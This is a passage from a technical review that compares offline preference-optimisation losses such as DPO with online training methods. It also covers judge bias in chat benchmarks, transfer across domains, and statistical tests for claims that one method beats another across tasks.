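The same judge was up to 23 points more accurate on mathematics with Arena-Hard's prompt than with AlpacaEval's. This is probably largely because Arena-Hard's prompt has the judge write its own answer before comparing the responses, while AlpacaEval's has it give a verdict immediately. On programming, neither judge was much better than chance. A rule that favoured the longer response chose the correct program only 31% of the time, so a preference for length could make a judge much less accurate there. Current judges are probably more accurate than these 2024 models, but the results show that naming the judge isn't enough to describe a scoring method.

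### Three chat benchmarks with one judge

AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench use different prompts, but if one judge scores all three, the scores share that judge's biases. Papers on offline losses often report wins on these benchmarks as three separate confirmations.

The measured lead of one method over another on benchmark $b$ is roughly

$$D_b=q+j+e_b$$

where $q$ is the true lead, $j$ is the judge's bias towards one method's style, and $e_b$ is noise from the choice of prompts. Averaging over benchmarks reduces the noise but leaves $j$ unchanged.

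Suppose $j$ typically has a size of 3 points and $e_b$ a size of 2. One benchmark then has a typical error of $\sqrt{3^2+2^2}=3.6$ points. Averaging three benchmarks with the same judge reduces this only to $\sqrt{3^2+2^2/3}=3.2$, whereas averaging three tests with independent errors would reduce it to 2.1. The three benchmarks therefore give about as much precision as 1.3 independent tests.

Leading on all three benchmarks is also weaker evidence of a better method than it seems. If two methods are equally good and the errors are independent, the new method has a 12.5% chance of leading on all three. The shared bias described above raises this to about 31% if the errors are normally distributed. The three scores also usually come from the same trained model, so random variation in its training run can affect all of them.

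The chat benchmarks in the Qwen3 sweep agreed with one another, but their main results all came from one judge, Qwen3-Next-80B. Arena-Hard and MT-Bench also used the same opponent, the model before preference training. The agreement could therefore reflect either response quality or a style that scores well on all the benchmarks.

Scoring methods can also disagree. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and the Elo rating ranked the settings similarly, with an average correlation of 0.92, but AlpacaEval 2 correlated negatively with all three. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that AlpacaEval 2's one-word verdicts may be the cause. It is also the only one of the four scores they report with a length adjustment, so the other three may have agreed partly because they rewarded longer responses.

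A more direct check is to have a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, score the same responses. Its overall chat ranking had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the first judge's at every model size from 1.7 billion parameters up, but −0.27 at 0.6 billion. Agreement was also weaker on some individual benchmarks, such as MT-Bench at 14 billion, where the correlation was 0.45. For the larger models, the choice between these two judges therefore made little difference to the overall ranking. However, the judges could also agree because both favour long responses, and detecting that would require human ratings or checkable answers.

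## Tests on other tasks and against online training

Most of the experiments so far used summaries, chat or school mathematics, and nearly all compared offline losses with one another. A developer with a different task needs to know whether the rankings of these losses hold there, and how much worse any offline loss performs than online training.

### From forum posts to news, and from engineering to cooking

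In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on preferences from one domain (the source) and tested them on another (the target). In one test, models trained on the forum posts of TL;DR summarised CNN/DailyMail news articles. In the other, models trained on answers from Reddit's AskEngineers forum answered questions from AskCulinary, a cooking forum.

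The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B with three offline methods (DPO, KTO and ORPO) and two online ones. The online methods were PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and rewards each one by how far its score exceeds the group's average. GPT-5 nano judged the models' responses against reference responses from the datasets.

They also tried two ways of adapting a model to the target domain without human preferences from that domain. The first adds target examples to the supervised stage. The second creates pseudo-labels by having a 70-billion-parameter Llama respond to each target prompt, then treating its response as chosen and the dataset's own response as rejected.

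The table gives the Llama model's win rates on summarisation. Each range covers two runs, one with a supervised stage before preference training and one without.

| Method | Forum data only, tested on posts | Forum data only, tested on news | News added to supervised stage, tested on news | Pseudo-labels, tested on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 57.3% | 83.4% |
| DPO | 85–90% | 38–58% | 68.5% | 78.5% |
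| KTO | 79–81% | 41–51% | 55.4% | 83.0% |
| ORPO | 61–64% | 35–48% | 57.0% | 82.4% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | 58.1% | 61.4% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 60.7% | 80.2% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods do best in the source domain but transfer poorly. They base this on the generalisation gap, the source win rate minus the target win rate. DPO's gap was over 30 points with forum data only, while PPO's was −15. But a higher source win rate widens the gap, and PPO's gap is negative partly because its summaries of forum posts were poor. The win rate on news matters more to a developer who needs news summaries. The online methods only just beat DPO's better run on that measure, and once the supervised stage included news, DPO led GRPO by 8 points despite its larger gap.

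With OLMo, the online methods' advantage on news mostly disappeared. Among models trained on forum data only, PPO scored 42%, GRPO 43% and DPO 40–42%, while an ORPO run scored highest at 54%. DPO again led after a supervised stage with news, scoring 67% to GRPO's 56%. The evidence therefore better supports the finding that DPO works well after the model has seen supervised examples from the target domain than the finding that online methods transfer better.

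Even this ranking depends on the settings. Each method was run with one set of hyperparameters, with β fixed at 0.1 for DPO and KTO. The main text gives the same learning rate for all three offline losses, but in the appendix DPO's is 12.5 times KTO's. If the appendix is right, some of DPO's lead over KTO could come from its higher learning rate.

The order of training stages had a larger effect than many differences between loss functions. The Llama model won 56.8% of comparisons on news after supervised training on news and then DPO on forum posts. Adding a supervised stage on forum posts between the two raised this to 65.6%.

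### A small gap that hides a lack of transfer

On question answering, the gaps were close to zero. Karouzos and colleagues take this as a sign that helpfulness carries over between forums, but Llama's win rates suggest that the gaps were small because the model started out better at cooking questions. Before any further training, it won 54.6% of comparisons on engineering questions and 61.4% on cooking questions. DPO on engineering data raised the engineering win rate by 6 to 9 points, to between 60.7% and 64.0%, and the cooking win rate by less than 1 point, to between 61.5% and 62.0%.

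The judge may also have missed a problem that Karouzos and colleagues describe as engineering-style rigour applied to cooking. When someone asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the DPO model explained how they soak up fat and prevent smoke and fires. Karouzos and colleagues note that judges often rate such answers as helpful. In a check of 60 response pairs per forum, individual annotators agreed with the judge 62% to 80% of the time. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking, so the judge was about as reliable as a single annotator.

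### Pseudo-labels and the loss of variety

Pseudo-labels produced the highest win rates on news for every method, but the test closely resembles the training. The pseudo-labelled pairs train the model to prefer the larger model's summary to the reference, and the test measures how often the trained model's summary beats the reference. The judge had already preferred the larger model's summary in 96.5% of 200 news pairs. Supervised training on the larger model's summaries reached 83.4% by itself, and no preference method did better. A tenth of the data was enough to reach 83.7%. The gain therefore seems to come from copying a stronger model and is not evidence for any preference loss.

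The copying also made the model's output less varied. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts. They measured semantic diversity as one minus the average similarity between summaries of the same prompt, so 0 means all 16 have the same meaning.

| Method (Llama) | Diversity, forum data only | Diversity, pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.07 |
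| KTO | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| ORPO | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| PPO | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| GRPO | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Karouzos and colleagues' claim that online training preserves diversity holds only for the runs with pseudo-labels. With forum data only, PPO was the least diverse method, and KTO, which is offline, was more diverse than either online method. Low diversity matters more on some tasks than on others. Sixteen near-identical ideas for a story would be much less useful than sixteen near-identical summaries of a news article, which may all be good.

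### Tasks with a few possible answers

Some preference tasks involve no open-ended writing. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. The correct label was the chosen response and the wrong label the rejected one. Supervised training reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO alone reached 89.46%, and DPO after nine epochs of supervised training reached 90.05%. Each figure comes from one run, so the order could be due to chance.

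The similarity of these results follows from the loss. Feng and Yang give a version of DPO without a reference model, and with two labels the probabilities $p_w$ and $p_l$ add up to one. If we write $z=\log(p_w/p_l)$, then $p_w=\sigma(z)$ and the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{supervised}}=-\log\sigma(z),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta z)$$

At β = 1, the supervised and DPO losses are identical. At the β of 0.2 that Feng and Yang chose, DPO puts more weight than the supervised loss on examples that the model already classifies confidently. If the correct label has a probability of 99%, the gradient with respect to $z$ is 0.010 in size under the supervised loss and 0.057 under DPO. But both losses decrease as $z$ increases.

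The kind of over-optimisation seen on summaries can't occur here, because any probability that the wrong label loses has to go to the correct one, though the model can still overfit. The experiment includes no variants of DPO, so it doesn't test losses designed to prevent drift towards unseen responses, and that drift can't happen in this task anyway.

*Pairwise Ranking Outperforms Single-Action RL for Offline Explanation Selection* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a policy picks one explanation from a fixed set and every candidate already has a score. DPO outperformed PPO and GRPO, and its results varied least across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.0006 in F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall). Because the data cover every possible choice, this result is weak evidence about how DPO would perform on tasks where the model writes its own response.

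### Search queries and scanned documents

Other tasks require generated text but have a fairly clear standard of success. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to interpret game search queries. It compares ordinary DPO with GR-DPO, which builds its preference pairs by comparing rewards within a group of responses. The score for the quality of the top 20 search results was 45.2 after supervised training, 49.6 after DPO and 54.1 after GR-DPO. Choosing the pairs differently therefore improved on DPO by about as much as DPO improved on supervised training.

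A better way of making preference pairs overtook DPO here. Studies of loss functions usually hold the pairs fixed, so they would miss this kind of gain.

*DharmaOCR* (2026) applies DPO to small models that transcribe images of documents, mainly to reduce degenerate text, such as endless repetition. The preference pairs come from comparing five responses to each document, and DPO trains the model away from the failed responses.

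DPO can therefore fix bad output on one task and cause it on another. If some of the sampled transcriptions break down, a developer can use them as rejected responses, so that the loss directly penalises that failure. The loss doesn't directly penalise drift towards unfamiliar responses, because no preference pair contains an example of it.

### The same loss, offline and online

Comparing DPO with PPO changes the loss, the reward model and the source of the responses together. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the source of the responses by using the IPO loss in both offline and online training. The responses came from the dataset in offline training, while in online training the current model wrote them and a preference model trained on the same dataset chose the better one. A separate "golden"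 preference model then scored the trained models. They ran this test on TL;DR, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues and conversations from Chatbot Arena.

Both online and offline training over-optimised, as win rates rose and then fell with increasing KL divergence. But online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. The difference in peaks was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on the other two datasets. Better tuning is unlikely to explain online training's advantage, because Tang and colleagues pooled the offline results from many settings but used a single group of settings online.

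The online runs used no extra human judgements, since their preference model was trained on the same pairs as the offline runs. One likely reason they did better is that the preference model could judge new responses. If the model in training starts to write 150-word summaries, the preference model can compare two of them and may penalise rambling, whereas offline training does not score those summaries. The preference model can also misjudge them, which is why online training over-optimises too.

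Tang and colleagues tested several more specific explanations. Neither more diverse responses nor better ones fully explained the gap. It persisted with larger models and with a loss that doesn't contrast two responses. The offline models were better than the online ones at telling which response in a pair was preferred but wrote worse responses, and the two abilities were almost uncorrelated.

Generating the dataset with a model close to the starting model did improve offline training. This result fits the theory better than the result on diversity does, because the proofs depend on how well the data represent the responses of a particular policy, and a very diverse dataset can still represent them badly.

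### DPO against PPO on dialogue and code

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on dialogue and code generation and reported that PPO did better in every experiment. They also proved that any policy that exactly solves the RLHF problem, for a reward model that fits the preference pairs, also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss do not solve the RLHF problem.

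Xu and colleagues' counterexample resembles the three-response example for RPO, in which a policy can minimise the DPO loss while favouring a response that is not in the only preference pair. In their version, the reference model never gives that response, so such a policy would have an infinite KL penalty and RLHF cannot select it. They also trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where DPO raised the probability of one response from 11% to 23% even though it was missing from the data.

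Xu and colleagues' strongest result on code doesn't measure the advantage of PPO over DPO, because it compares two complete systems that differ in many ways. Their 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO scored 22.4% on CodeContest, a set of competition programming problems, while the earlier 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode system scored 16.4%. They also identified which details make PPO perform well, such as large batches and a gradually updated reference model. A developer who uses PPO without these details may see a smaller advantage.

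*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained models with DPO and PPO on the same preference data and found smaller differences. On average, PPO scored 1.3 points higher on reasoning, 2.9 on coding, 2.3 on safety and 3.4 on AlpacaEval 2, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness.

### How often the responses need renewing

There are many options between a fixed dataset and fully online training. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how often they replaced the copy of the model that wrote the responses. In the offline runs, the starting model wrote every response. They replaced the copy with the current model every 5, 10 or 100 training updates in the semi-online runs, and after every update in the fully online runs.

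They trained separate models for mathematics and chat. The mathematics training used problems from NuminaMath, and a program checked the answers. The chat training used requests that people had made to ChatGPT (the WildChat dataset), and a reward model picked the best and worst responses. The first two columns of results below give accuracy after training on mathematics, and the last two give win rates or scores after training on chat. GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval 2, which includes the length correction, and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

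| Training | Response writer updated | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, offline | Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, semi-online | Every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | | |
| DPO, semi-online | Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, semi-online | Every 5 updates | | | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, online | Every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
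| GRPO, online | Every update | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved between 44% and 56% of the online gain on each of the four tests. The similar results in mathematics and chat are good evidence that the gap isn't specific to one task or to the use of a judge. The offline data also favoured DPO, since the reference model wrote them and they therefore came closer to meeting the proofs' assumptions than UltraFeedback's pairs do. On the chat task, Lanchantin and colleagues chose every model's checkpoint by its reward on held-out prompts, so the offline model's smaller gain isn't simply due to training for too long.

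Online DPO beat offline DPO by 30 points on AlpacaEval 2, while the four offline pairwise losses that Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned for a model of this size were within 1.5 points of one another. The two studies used different starting models and data, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a developer who can sample new responses will probably gain more from doing so than from changing the loss.

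Fully online training may not be necessary. On mathematics, generating new responses every 100 updates worked as well as generating them after every update. This is more efficient because many machines can generate responses in parallel while training continues. On chat, an interval of 100 updates made training too unstable, but intervals of 5 and 10 did well. The interval of 10 still scored 7 points lower than fully online DPO on Arena-Hard.

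All of these results come from one starting model, and the reported errors don't include variation between training runs. The smaller differences in the table, such as those between online DPO and GRPO, are therefore uncertain. On chat, each of the two won on one benchmark.

### How online training goes wrong

Online training has its own forms of over-optimisation, which depended on the task in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. On mathematics, when they kept the reference model fixed, responses could become much shorter, and the validation reward then fell. On chat, responses grew longer because the reward model tended to score longer responses higher, so they selected checkpoints using a length-adjusted reward. A penalty on long responses might help on chat but could make the collapse on mathematics worse.

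The entropy of the model's next-token predictions dropped sharply on mathematics in every online and semi-online run, and dropped less on chat. Shi and colleagues had proposed falling entropy as a warning sign for offline training on chat-style data. In the online mathematics runs, entropy fell even when accuracy ended well above the offline model's, so a developer who stopped training at the first fall might have stopped too early.

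Training on one task could make a model worse at another. After online DPO on chat, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on mathematics raised the Arena-Hard score only from 27.8 to 34.9. A model trained on both kinds of prompt together scored 57.3% on MATH500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard, about as well as the specialised models or better. In Li's tests, GSM8K models showed little transfer to MATH, and there seems to be even less transfer between mathematics and chat.

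### Why a better offline loss can still trail

Offline mitigations such as χPO stop a model from moving too far towards responses that the data don't cover. This prevents a bad result but also keeps the model away from good responses that are rare in the data.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the starting model's summaries is excellent. A dataset with two summaries for each of 1,000 posts will contain about two excellent ones, too few for a cautious method to learn much from. In online training, the model first learns from summaries that are good but not excellent. If these resemble the excellent ones, the model may soon write an excellent summary 5% of the time, and its next 2,000 summaries will contain about 100 excellent ones. Online training thus improves the coverage of excellent summaries as it goes on, which no loss can do with a fixed dataset.

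Online training can also remove the problem that a mitigation was meant to solve. Lanchantin and colleagues added a supervised loss on the chosen response to their online and semi-online DPO runs on mathematics, much as RPO does offline, and saw no benefit. They explain that the chosen responses hadn't become much less likely without it. They also tried pairing every correct solution with every wrong one, instead of one random pair per problem. This made no substantial difference, although comparisons within groups had helped a good deal in the offline search experiment. The tasks and exact methods differ, so online sampling may not explain the difference in results, but improvements found offline need retesting online.

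Online training is not guaranteed to do better than offline training. In the search experiment, GR-DPO and GRPO used the same kind of comparison. The only difference was that GR-DPO, the offline method, used responses from a fixed model, while GRPO used responses from the model as it trained. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* reports that GRPO became unstable when the reward combined several components. With a single reward for search quality, the gap between the two methods disappeared.

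In Li's experiments, how online training compared with offline methods also depended on model size. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the online method SGRPO scored 32.5% on GSM8K, slightly below the best offline methods, and cost 46 times as much. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it had the largest gain of any method. Li suggests that the larger model wrote enough correct solutions for early gains in training to lead to further gains.

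This is a general limit on learning from checkable answers, since a method that compares right with wrong needs at least one of each. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and writes eight solutions, the probability of getting both kinds is

$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8$$

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that eight independent attempts include both a correct and an incorrect answer is 94% when $p$ is 0.3, but only 15% when $p$ is 0.02 or 0.98. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip about half of the mathematics problems in each batch because the attempts were all correct or all incorrect. On a task that the model almost never solves, a fixed dataset with correct solutions from people or stronger models may be more useful than the model's own attempts.

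### When offline data are the only option

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) acknowledges that online training may often produce better results, but still considers offline methods worth developing. They are most clearly useful when new responses cannot be scored. For example, a company may have records of which replies led customers to cancel their subscriptions, but it cannot find out how customers would have reacted to a reply it never sent. It could train a reward model on the records and use that online, as in the experiment by Tang and colleagues, but the results would then depend on how well the reward model scores unfamiliar replies.

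Online training can also be too expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains a research agent, for which a single response is a long series of steps taken to complete a task. The supervised model first makes several attempts at each task. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gives four preference pairs per task, about 21,000 in total. DPO then trains the model on these pairs without further attempts.

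### Why a recipe's choice of loss is weak evidence

A developer may also look at which loss other teams chose for a finished model. Recent recipes give quite different reasons. *OffSeeker* uses DPO to avoid the expense of online training. *DharmaOCR* uses the original DPO loss and describes it as computationally simple and stable in practice. *BiasGRPO* (2026) aims to reduce social bias in a model's output, and uses IPO as its offline method because a 2024 study by Allam found it the most effective DPO variant for that purpose. The search experiment, by contrast, ran its own comparison, in which GR-DPO beat DPO on the search data.

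Efficiency and stability are good reasons to use a loss, but they don't show that it produces the best model. Researchers may also design the rest of a training recipe around the loss they chose. *DharmaOCR* kept about 21% of its candidate pairs, using filters that drew on earlier analyses of how DPO behaves during training. If another loss gave worse results in the same recipe, the filtering might be the reason.

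The success of a finished model is even harder to attribute, since it also reflects the base model, the supervised data and any later training. Teams also borrow recipes from one another. If ten teams adopt DPO because it worked for an earlier team, their choice adds very little evidence beyond that team's experiment, unless some of them also trained with another loss and tuned it just as much.

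## Choosing tasks and comparisons that support a broader claim

How much evidence a new loss or mitigation needs depends on what its developers claim. Evidence for one claim may not support another. For example, χPO prevented very poor results on TL;DR but did not raise the best result. The table gives the minimum evidence needed to support each of four common claims.

| Claim | Least evidence |
|---|---|
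| It works on this task | One task and several seeds, scored on prompts that played no part in tuning. The method beats the starting model and supervised training, and at least matches tuned DPO. |
| It raises peak quality | Full training curves at several values of β for every method, with the best β inside the range tried. New runs at the best settings confirm the lead. |
| It resists poor settings | Final scores for every method over a list of settings that the researchers fixed in advance, including typical and worst results. |
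| It is better in general | At least six tasks that differ in relevant ways, with tuning on each, more than one model family and size, the nearest rival mitigation, and a statistical test across tasks. |

To test the claim about poor settings, researchers have to decide which settings count as poor. A shared list could be unfair, because the same β can be ordinary for one loss function and extreme for another. One solution is to take the settings that worked best for each method on the other tasks and measure how much quality the method loses when it uses them on this one. This reproduces the mistake developers make when they borrow a setting from a paper. The test requires no extra runs if the team has already tried the same grid of settings on every task.

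### Ways in which tasks should differ

According to *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a recurring theme in the literature is that alignment results are sensitive to the quality and distribution of preference data. Five properties of a task seem especially likely to change how an offline loss behaves.

One factor in choosing tasks is how far the dataset's responses are from the model's own outputs. A team can estimate this by comparing the average log-probability per token that the starting model gives to the dataset's responses with the average it gives to its own.

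Coverage, meaning how well the data represent what the best possible policy would write, is related to distance but different. If the starting model wrote every response, the distance is zero, but the data may still contain almost no excellent responses. A stronger model's responses may include many excellent ones that the starting model would hardly ever write. Nobody can measure coverage directly, but a team can reduce it on purpose, for example by removing all the long responses.

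Label noise matters because a loss that fits every pair closely will also fit the mislabelled ones. Several people could relabel a few hundred pairs to estimate the noise, or the team could flip a known share of the labels.

Length affects the DPO loss directly, since ρ sums log-probability changes over the tokens in a response. Suppose training makes every token of the chosen response 2% more likely and leaves the rejected response unchanged. ρ is then about 1 for a 50-token response and about 20 for a 1,000-token one. At β = 0.1, the gradient weight falls to 0.48 for the short pair and 0.12 for the long one. A β that works well for summaries may therefore work poorly for long solutions.

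The last property is how a task is scored. A program that checks answers does not reward a particular style, but it also ignores clarity and tone. Other tasks are scored by overlap with a reference text. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) used such overlap scores in preliminary tests on two Amazon review-writing tasks and found that IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO did not consistently beat DPO.

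### Six tasks

The set below varies all five properties while keeping to text, so that one starting model can attempt every task.

| Task | Preference pairs | Scoring | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum summaries (TL;DR) | Short responses, human labels | Judge, with a human check | Whether the method prevents a decline that several groups have observed |
| Varied chat (UltraFeedback) | Longer responses from many other models | Judge, with a length correction | Failures when the data are far from the model's own outputs |
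| Helpfulness dialogues | Human labels, 20% of them flipped on purpose | Judge, with a human check | Whether the method fits wrong labels |
| Competition mathematics | Long solutions by the starting model, with almost no label noise | Program checks the answer | Whether the method makes correct steps less likely because wrong solutions share them |
| Programming | Few pairs: a stronger model's correct programs against the starting model's failures | Program runs tests | Whether a cautious method ignores good responses that it would rarely write |
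| Interpreting search queries | Very short, structured responses that cover most plausible outputs | Program compares with the correct output | Whether the method helps even where drift is unlikely |

The search task is a control because it gives the model little room to drift towards unfamiliar responses. A mitigation that works by preventing drift should therefore make little difference on it. If the mitigation outperforms DPO by as much on search as on summaries, its advantage probably has another cause, such as better tuning.

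Testing a method on six tasks that differ in many ways doesn't reveal which difference affects the results. If the method wins on every task scored by a judge and loses on every task with checkable answers, the type of scoring may explain the split, but length and label noise also differ between the two groups. Researchers could then change one property at a time, for instance by keeping UltraFeedback's prompts and having the starting model write new responses.

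AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench would count as one task here, because all three would test the same trained model and usually share a judge.

### What each comparison rules out

| Comparison | Explanation that it rules out |
|---|---|
| Starting supervised model | The model was already this good |
| Supervised training on the chosen responses | The gain comes from copying good responses, and the rejected ones add nothing |
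| Tuned DPO | The new method only had better settings |
| DPO stopped early | The method only slows training down |
| DPO with a stronger β | The method only rescales β |
| Nearest rival mitigation | An existing fix works just as well |
| Online training, where sampling is possible | A developer would do better to collect new responses |

Supervised training on the chosen responses is easy to leave out of a comparison, but supervised training can be hard to beat. In Li's corrected runs at 1.5 billion parameters, it did better on GSM8K than any of the offline preference methods. However, those supervised runs trained on reference solutions, while the preference pairs contained the models' own solutions, so the comparison doesn't show how well training on the chosen responses alone would have done.

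Early stopping and a stronger β are the most direct alternatives to a mitigation, and including them as baselines takes almost no extra work, since a DPO search that saves checkpoints already contains both. If DPO at half an epoch matches the new method after two epochs, the new method may still be convenient, but it hasn't raised peak quality.

A new method's closest competitor is one that changes the same part of training. *LSC-DPO* (2026) proposes a way to control the learning signal in DPO and compares it with ten other methods. Two of these, β-DPO and ε-DPO, also adjust β, and the paper also tests against β schedules fixed before training. This is a strong choice of baselines, because a fixed schedule that worked equally well would make the more complicated method unnecessary. The range of tasks is narrower, with preference training on UltraFeedback and Anthropic's dialogues.

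An online method receives information that an offline one doesn't. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) considers it unfair to compare purely offline DPO with a method that keeps receiving rewards, and gives DPO some online exploration too. When researchers test a new offline loss, an online result is more useful as a measure of how much quality remains to be gained than as a baseline to beat. They should also report how many new responses and judgements the online method used.

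### Combining results across tasks

Averaging raw scores can mislead, because a point on one task may not mean the same as a point on another. Suppose method A leads method B by 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 points on five tasks and trails by 12 on the sixth. A wins five of the six tasks but trails by 0.3 points on average. The 12-point loss could be a serious failure, or the sixth task could be one where all scores vary widely.

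In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) considers averages across tasks meaningful mainly when the tasks are closely related. He recommends rank-based tests, which are less sensitive to a single extreme result.

The simplest alternative to averaging is the sign test, which only counts wins. If A and B are equally good, each has a 50% chance of winning any task, so the probability that one of them wins all six is

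$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^6=0.031$$

A two-sided sign test needs at least six tasks to give a p-value below 0.05, and with six, the method must win on all of them. Five wins out of five give p = 0.0625, and five out of six give p = 0.22. With nine tasks, eight wins are enough (p = 0.039). Demšar's table of critical values lists five wins out of five as significant in a two-tailed test, but this result passes 0.05 only in a one-sided test.

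Six tasks also give the test little power. If A beats B on 80% of the tasks the claim covers, it will win on all six only 26% of the time.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of each lead. It ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their direction, then adds up the ranks of A's wins and of its losses. In the example above, A's wins have ranks 1 to 5, which add up to 15, and its loss has rank 6, so the p-value is 0.44. If A had lost the sixth task by only 0.5 points, the loss would have had rank 1 and the p-value would have been 0.0625. With six tasks, A still has to win all six for a significant result, but with seven it can lose one if that loss is one of the two smallest differences.

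To compare more than two methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks all the methods on each task and compares their average ranks. If it finds a difference, researchers can look for pairs of methods whose average ranks differ by at least

$$\mathrm{CD}=q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where $k$ is the number of methods, $N$ is the number of tasks, and $q$ comes from a table.

Among the eight losses that Gorbatovski and colleagues compared on TL;DR, UltraFeedback with the larger Llama, and mathematics with the larger Qwen, IPO and two-stage ORPO have the best average rank, 3.2, and ASFT has the worst, 7.7. The Friedman statistic is 8.1, well below the 14.1 needed for significance, though this threshold is only approximate with three tasks. The critical difference between average ranks is 6.1, so even the 4.5-rank gap between the best and worst losses would be too small. Six tasks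 would reduce the critical difference to 4.3, or to 3.8 if the researchers compared each loss only with DPO. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”*, describe more powerful procedures for comparing every pair.

Ranks, though, can make noise look like a clear order. On MATH, Li's five models were almost level, but ranking them would still put one first and another fifth. Mahadik and colleagues averaged z-scores, which have much the same problem because they divide each benchmark's scores by their standard deviation. Researchers should therefore publish the lead on each task, with its uncertainty, alongside any combined result.

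All these tests treat the tasks as independent and as a fair sample of those the claim covers. Researchers choose their tasks, so they should at least fix the list before seeing any results. If a team tests two equally good methods on seven tasks and may drop one result, the chance that one method wins all six remaining tasks is 12.5%, compared with 3.1% if the team had fixed six tasks in advance.

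### Testing for an effect on at least k tasks

A significant sign test suggests that A tends to win, but it doesn't show on how many of the tested tasks A is truly better. Researchers often estimate this number by counting the tasks with a p-value below 0.05. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, show that this count is unreliable. They simulated comparisons on 100 independent datasets with no true differences, and the count was above zero in 96% of the simulations.

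To test whether A is better on at least $k$ tasks, their alternative sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the $k$-th smallest by $N-k+1$. An invented example with six tasks shows the calculation.

| k | k-th smallest p-value | Multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 6 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 5 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 4 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 3 | 0.045 |
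| 5 | 0.040 | 2 | 0.080 |
| 6 | 0.300 | 1 | 0.300 |

The result stays below 0.05 up to k = 4, so the team can claim an effect on at least four of the six tasks. That claim requires the fourth-smallest p-value to be at most 0.0167. Simple counting would have given five tasks.

This version remains valid when the tasks are related, for instance because they share a judge. Dror and colleagues recommend a more powerful version, based on Fisher's method, for independent tasks. In a simulation where some of the datasets were correlated, the Fisher version gave at least one false positive 23% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the version above.

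The p-values should come from repeated training runs. Dror and colleagues mostly tested finished systems on many test items, which suits a claim about those systems. A claim about a loss function must also account for random variation between training runs, so each method needs several seeds on each task.

This test and the sign test can disagree without either being wrong. Demšar imagines an algorithm that beats another on all 1,000 datasets, but never by a statistically significant margin. The first algorithm is almost certainly better overall, although no single dataset is enough to show it.

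### Showing that two methods are about equal

As with Li's 20 variants, finding no significant difference doesn't show that methods are equally good. To show that two methods are about equal, researchers have to choose in advance a margin, such as 2 points, below which a difference is unimportant. They then test whether they can rule out a lead of 2 points or more in either direction. They can do so at the usual 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and 2.

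A difference can be detectable and still be too small to matter under a study's chosen margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared ratings of a small trained model with those of GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale, with a margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, which excludes both zero and any difference as large as the margin.

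Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, work out how many runs such a test needs. If the methods are truly equal, an 80% chance of establishing it requires roughly

$$n\approx\frac{17\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per method, where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the margin. Their own earlier comparison of two image-model training methods used two runs per method, which gave it only about a 3% chance of success. They estimate that it needed twelve.

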